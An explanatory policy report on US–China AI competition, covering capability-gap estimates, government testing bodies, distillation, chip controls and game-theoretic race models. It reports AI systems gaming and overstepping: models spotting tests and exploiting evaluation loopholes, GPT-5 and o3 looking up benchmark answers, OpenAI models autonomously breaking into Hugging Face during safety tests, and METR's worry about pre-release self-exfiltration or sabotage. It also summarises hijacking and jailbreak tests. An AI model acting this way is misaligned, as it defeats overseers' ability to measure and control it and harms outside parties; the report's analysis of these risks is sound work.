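# Competition between the United States and other countries in AI, and its effect on national testing and safety policy

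## Who is competing in AI, and who tests AI models for governments?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, programming or planning. The leading systems today run on general-purpose models, which developers build by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text, images and other data until it can do many different jobs. Governments want companies in their own countries to build the best models, partly for economic and military reasons. The United States and China are the main rivals, and their competition now shapes the safety debate over whether a government should test a powerful model before the public can use it, and how long that testing may take.

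### What countries compete over

Countries compete most visibly over AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Curators choose the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance or number of citations, so the count is only a rough guide to activity and a poor measure of quality. China leads in the number of AI papers published and patents granted.

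Training and running a large AI model takes huge amounts of computing power, or "compute", which comes from chips. Customs records give some idea of where this compute goes. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes for itself. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Because the supply chain is so narrow, governments can restrict access to chips, and the United States does so with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

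A country gains little from a good AI model if nobody uses it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, lists faster adoption of AI "across government and industry" among the things the administration was encouraging. Sales abroad also matter because foreign customers pay for the next round of chips and come to depend on the supplier. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American developers. But revenue understates China's reach because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models for free.

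U.S. forces have already used AI in at least two operations, in Venezuela and in Iran, according to *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), by an Atlantic Council commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reports that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has credited AI tools with cutting some tasks from hours or even days to seconds.

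Other governments are trying to build "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power under their own control, but Stanford HAI still finds advanced models and large-scale compute in only a few countries. The rest mostly buy, regulate or test what American and Chinese companies make. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. Governments that want to examine a new model, including the American government, therefore usually have to get it from a company.

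### From training to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The World Internet Conference is a China-based body with contributors from many countries.

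The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages such a model goes through before customers use it. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This gives it broad knowledge but leaves its behavior unrefined. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalize the ones they don't, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is the finished system built around the model GPT-5.

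The filters belong to what developers call safeguards: the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help.

Companies first use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. After internal use, a developer may give the model to a few trusted partners before making it available to everyone.

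A company can make a model publicly available in two ways. Most often it keeps the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, so the company can watch for abuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. It can also release an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) anyone can download, run and change. Researchers and poorer users gain a lot from open-weight models, but nobody can recall them once they are released, and users can more easily remove their safeguards and run them where no one is monitoring.

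A model can be tested at almost any stage: during training, before staff start using it, before release, or afterward. Pre-deployment testing, which is at the center of the policy debate, means evaluation of a model before its public release, here usually by a government body. Testers at that stage see something close to the finished product. But *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that a capable model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while only staff had access to it, and that a test just before release would not catch this. METR compares AI companies to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take security measures long before any product leaves the building.

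Early tests examine an unfinished model whose abilities may still grow, but waiting leaves less time for testing. According to the Atlantic Council, leading developers have recently released a new frontier model roughly every two weeks. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model, when they used to get weeks. Testing after release avoids the deadline, but for an open-weight model, the results can only describe what the public already has.

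### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might set up 50 small computer networks, each with a known security flaw and a secret code hidden behind it. The model gets hacking tools and a limited time to find each code. If it finds 30 of the 50, it scores 60%, and the tester can compare that score with those of last year's model or a rival's model. Real tests often produce simple scores like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the flaws present in real software.

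Whether a score of 60% means the model is dangerous depends on how hard the networks were, whether a human novice could have done as well, and what the flaws would give an attacker access to in the real world. For hacking ability, the United States has assigned an intelligence agency to decide what score is too high, and keeps the threshold secret.

Some tests measure ability and safeguards together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the U.S. government's civilian testing body. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that either an honest chemist or someone who wants to make a poison might ask them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale also looked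 at safeguards and found that models that recognized a question as dual-use usually answered it anyway.

To measure a model's ability alone, testers have to prevent its safeguards from affecting the results. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, however skilled it is, but a criminal who later found a way around the refusals could use that skill in full. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. In red teaming, by contrast, people actively look for ways past the safeguards and for other weak points.

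A high score is better evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into 30 networks clearly has the skill, but one that breaks into none may lack it, or the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability might go undetected before release. High scores can mislead too if a model has seen the questions in its training data, which is why Scale kept the DualChem questions private.

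### Three meanings of "safety"

People in this debate use "safety" for three different concerns, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which someone asks a model for help with a crime or a weapon and the model provides it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

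A model can also act against its developers' intentions without a malicious user. Researchers call the effort to make a model reliably do what its developers intend "alignment". In July 2026, during safety tests run by OpenAI, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Axios reported that the models did this autonomously. The incident supports much of METR's warning, because the harm occurred before release, during testing meant to prevent it.

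Harm to national security differs from both because it is defined by its victim, whatever the cause. It includes an enemy's use of AI against power grids or military networks, the theft of an American model by foreign spies, and reliance on a rival's model that contains a backdoor. In that last case, the user may not be misusing the model, and the model may be working exactly as its maker intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the U.S. Congress, finds an apparent shift in federal policy from safety (alignment with human values) toward security (protection from threats such as cyberattacks).

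The distinction matters for testing, as the 50 networks show. A model's score on them gives some evidence about both misuse and national security, because a criminal and a foreign army could use the same hacking skill. It gives very little evidence about whether the model would break into a network without being told to. Executive Order 14409 classifies models only by their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that hacked poorly but deceived its developers.

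### The testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the U.S. government's main point of contact with AI companies. The Commerce Department called it the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It runs unclassified tests of what AI models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to it.

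CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of U.S. agencies that tests models for dangers in fields from nuclear security to conventional weapons. It began in November 2024 and had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

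The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects U.S. military networks, uses classified tests to assess how well AI models can hack. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of that decision, although most of the order's scheme is voluntary.

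CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, the government's main office for overseeing frontier AI. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but in July 2026 Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Unlike the British and American institutes, it is backed by legally binding rules, which took effect in August 2025 and are due to be enforced a year later, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*.

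China's Cyberspace Administration is the country's internet regulator and its chief online censor. Companies must pass its security assessment before they offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public, and the result depends heavily on political content.

In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so CAISI appears on its website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the official term covers the same technologies as before.

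### Two claims about rivalry and oversight

Two claims about AI competition recur in American policy, and both appear in the opening section of Executive Order 14409. One is that rivalry makes collaboration between government and industry necessary. Trump promised in the order to "work closely with industry" so that secure technology reaches the country's defenders quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point at the White House in September 2026, where technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on safe development. He said "we can win safely" if companies and the administration work together, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The reasoning is that companies have the models and most of the people who understand them, while governments have secret information about weapons and foreign spying.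 The claim holds only if joint testing finds dangers that a company would miss alone, without the United States losing its lead.

The other claim is that oversight would erode the US lead. According to the order, the United States is ahead partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the text expressly rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license. The administration evidently believes both claims and reconciles them by keeping the collaboration voluntary. But the second claim rests on three assumptions that its supporters usually don't spell out in full. The review has to delay the release, which it will not do if it runs alongside tests the company would have carried out anyway. The delay has to be long enough to matter relative to the capability gap, the time by which one country's best models trail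 another's on the same tests. And the rival has to keep advancing during the review.

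## How far ahead is the United States, and what do its tests of Chinese models show?

For most of 2026, the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones on measures that combine many tests. Other estimates range from a few weeks to a year or more.

### Measuring the gap in months

The usual way to measure the U.S. lead is to count the months between a U.S. model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number.

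OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, came out on March 14, 2023, and scores about 126 on the index. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024, 14 months later. That is the longest gap in Epoch AI's data, and the shortest is four months. To get the average, Epoch AI measures the gap for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score on that day and finds when the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months, and every model that set a new record on the index was American.

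Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly. OpenAI released o3, which scores about 147, in April 2025. By mid-December no Chinese model had passed it, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest, scored about 145. The gap was then eight months and still growing. An estimate made the week after a big Chinese release will therefore be much smaller than one made the week before.

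CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for marking exams, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old,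 so CAISI estimated the gap at eight months.

### Estimates from 2026

Several later estimates are close to that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has estimated it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

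Some estimates are much lower. In May Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. After the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, cut its estimate of the gap from the usual six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went further in its headline. So did Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Before Kimi K3, Stanford's AI Index had suggested that China had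 largely erased the American advantage in quality, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported.

President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was at least a year ahead. None of the 2026 measurements above shows a lead that long. Trump's figure could be right only if American companies' unreleased models are far better than their released ones, or if the tests miss something important.

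Better measurement might not settle whether the United States should slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI's scores on individual tests show how both estimates could be honest.

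| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

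Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show much of a difference between them even if one exists. The questions for ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are not public, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the size of the differences, because the hacking challenges are public and have the largest difference in the table.

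Developers prefer tests that suit them. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But a week later, British and American government testers found that K3 was far behind on hacking.

Some estimates of the gap are in percentages and others in months, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put China 3% behind on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. By late November, the research firm Artificial Analysis had the top American model at 65 points on its own index and the top Chinese model at 47, which is 28% lower.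 Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. How many months a percentage represents depends on how quickly scores rise. If American models took half a year to gain their last two points on LiveBench, the 3% gap would equal six months.

The American lead also varies by skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Since Executive Order 14409 singles out models by their hacking ability, the four-month gap is arguably more relevant to American release policy.

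All these measurements are based on public release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. For this reason, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, which would put the true lead at about nine months. The added two months are the writer's personal estimate, and outsiders can't test unreleased models to check it.

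### Copying models through their outputs

Chinese developers may be closer to their American competitors than their own resources would have allowed, because they can learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and uses its answers to train another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation has many legitimate uses. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over "adversarial" distillation, in which a developer extracts answers in bulk from a competitor's model without the competitor's consent.

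In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly for programming by AI agents, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. ChinaTalk reports that a further accusation in September, against Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a Chinese academic view, that American companies are describing a widely accepted industry technique as theft.

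Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. The most explicit estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk sets out the steps. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap of 6.5 months, which is close to the measured one.

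The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove much. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and a smaller gain from copying combined with a larger one from engineering would produce the same total. Interconnects doubts that copying explains Z.ai's progress. Z.ai credits more computing power and a wider range of training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. A developer can't extract those environments, or the systems that run them, from another model's answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models because of it.

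American companies are now making their models harder to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful as training data, and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that these measures cut the data lost to distillers by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, in-house attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before the changes and in under 1% afterward. But customers who use a model to write software still have to see the code and most of the steps the model took, and competitors can train on those.

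The source of China's progress may matter more to the argument about oversight than how many months its models are behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that depends on the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and spying. If the dependent part is large, Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat whenever American companies delayed a release.

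### How chip controls affect the gap

The American advantage is easiest to see in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). U.S. export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve this advantage.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if together they account for 13 months of the gap, each accounts for a little over three. By this estimate, a rule that halved Chinese developers' computing power would widen the gap by about three months, and a smuggling network that doubled it would narrow the gap by the same amount.

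Chinese companies have gotten around the controls mainly by obtaining restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers or by renting time on chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Until recently, renting let them use the hardware without importing it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips entirely. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has already delayed its releases, and suggests that the gap between U.S. and Chinese models could reach nine months if the crackdown on distillation also works.

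Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new Chinese model came as close to the frontier as the last. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months and six months old if it releases one a year, so the average gap would grow by three months. Other Chinese companies could offset some of this increase by releasing models in between, unless the same rule slows them too.

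It is too early to see any of this in the measurements, because CAISI's summer tests covered models that Chinese developers had trained before the rule existed. Controls may also lose force over time, because they push Chinese companies to do more with domestic hardware. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst saw the progress of its models as a sign that restrictions on Nvidia chips might matter less than Washington hoped. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips were improving quickly but still faced major bottlenecks.

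### CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled the best American models and, according to the company, cost very little to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In his AI Action Plan later that year, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its first such study, on DeepSeek, in September.

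CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models also performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

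The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on U.S. frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole users' login details.

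CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, exposing more users to any weaknesses in the models.

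CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own computers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes. The tests therefore excluded any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app. The results are a good guide for a business that builds an agent with a downloaded model, but less so for someone who uses DeepSeek's chatbot. The 94% figure also measures how readily the model complied, rather than its skill. A compliant model is more dangerous if it is also good at hacking, and in 2025 DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than the US models.

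### Kimi and the newer Chinese models

In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook it the following spring. This time, CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than the 2025 results might suggest. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's automated attacks, which adapt to each model, needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly about crime, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on web browser software. It also answered more sensitive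 biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, and CAISI changed some of its tests between the studies, so these results are weak evidence that Chinese models in general became safer.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and days before the planned release of its weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the leading American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

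The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network required 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

That one success arguably matters more for public safety than the gap with the American models, because it means a model intended for free download can, at least occasionally, take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. Real networks would be harder to take over, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model anyway.

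### A tester with a stake in the result

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also writes the chip rules and promotes American exports. When the DeepSeek study came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST lists CAISI's official duties, which include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A study that finds Chinese models weak and unsafe is useful to a government that wants other countries to buy American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap between American and Chinese models while CAISI showed a widening one.

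Despite this interest, CAISI's published results don't look like advertising. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind American models is only a month more than Epoch AI's long-run average. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was good value and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. For the V4 Pro study, it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, which removes one easy way to bias a comparison. It has also published embarrassing details about American models. When CAISI checked the records of one hacking benchmark, it found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 once, while DeepSeek's models never did.

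Outsiders can check much of this work. They can download the same Chinese models, run the public benchmarks, and copy the settings and limits that CAISI lists in its GLM-5.2 report. But they can't rerun PortBench, the hijacking test or the sets of malicious requests, because CAISI keeps these private. To check its own setup, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

They also can't obtain the American models in the form that CAISI used for its capability tests. For those tests, companies gave CAISI versions with the added filters switched off. For the tests of safeguards, CAISI used the public versions with the filters on. It ran the Chinese models without added filters in both cases, because a customer who downloads them gets none. Each choice makes sense for its own purpose, but the American models' high hacking score and good record of refusals come from different setups,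 and the public can use only the one with filters.

The Kimi K3 results are the hardest to verify because the two institutes did not name the American models they used for comparison. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Small differences between scores also call for caution. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment 15 days later gave the same model 24%. That three-point change is small next to the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it is more than a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

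## Does competition make developers spend less on safety?

A developer with a rival just behind it may feel less able to delay a release for more testing than one that is far ahead. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this pressure. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how close the rivals are and how much each minds losing. Since 2025, AI companies have behaved partly as the models predict. But they were mostly responding to one another, and there is much less evidence about how competition with China affects their safety work.

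### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

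If the winning team's AI works, that team gets a payoff of 1 and the others each get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds another winning. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the rival might take more risks and overtake it. How safe the leader can be while staying ahead depends on which of two options the rival prefers.

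If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, in which case the rival gets 1 − e. The rival's expected payoff is therefore s(1 − e).

To win, the rival has to make up for its lower capability by cutting precautions, so its safety level must be just below s − D. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, so the rival's expected gain is almost s − D.

The rival gives way if that pays at least as well as overtaking:

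s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

This simplifies to se ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that meets the condition, and it can't go above 1:

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from giving way and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking, so it has no reason to cut safety further. If the leader chose s = 0.6, the rival could get almost 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.3 by giving way. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

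| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

A larger lead can therefore make developers safer, while greater hostility offsets that benefit. This gives people who want the United States to stay well ahead of China a real argument, because a bigger lead would give American developers more room to test. But a policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave D/e unchanged. Only the rival's enmity counts in the derivation, since the leader only has to worry about how badly the other side wants to overtake it.

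D measures the lead in units of score, not months. One unit is the score a developer loses by going from no precautions to complete ones. If complete precautions would delay a developer by a year, a six-month lead would be D = 0.5, and the leader would take complete precautions only if its rival were no more than moderately hostile. If they would take three months, the same lead would be D = 2, and the leader would take complete precautions against any rival in the model. Nobody can put the measured gap between American and Chinese models into the formula without knowing how long complete precautions take.

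Adding teams raises the chance of disaster when capabilities are public. If e = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For the same two teams, with e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own, and to 42% if both teams know both.

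A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. Private information can still be more dangerous when the teams are less hostile. If hostility (e) is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster with private information and 67% with public information.

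Published tests like CAISI's bring AI competition closer to the model's public case, in which each side knows how capable the other is. In this model, a report that the rival is far behind should make the leader more careful, and a report that the rival has caught up should make both sides less careful.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two competing states, then

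P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 88% of the time when m = 10. As m becomes very large, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety returns to min(1, D/e).

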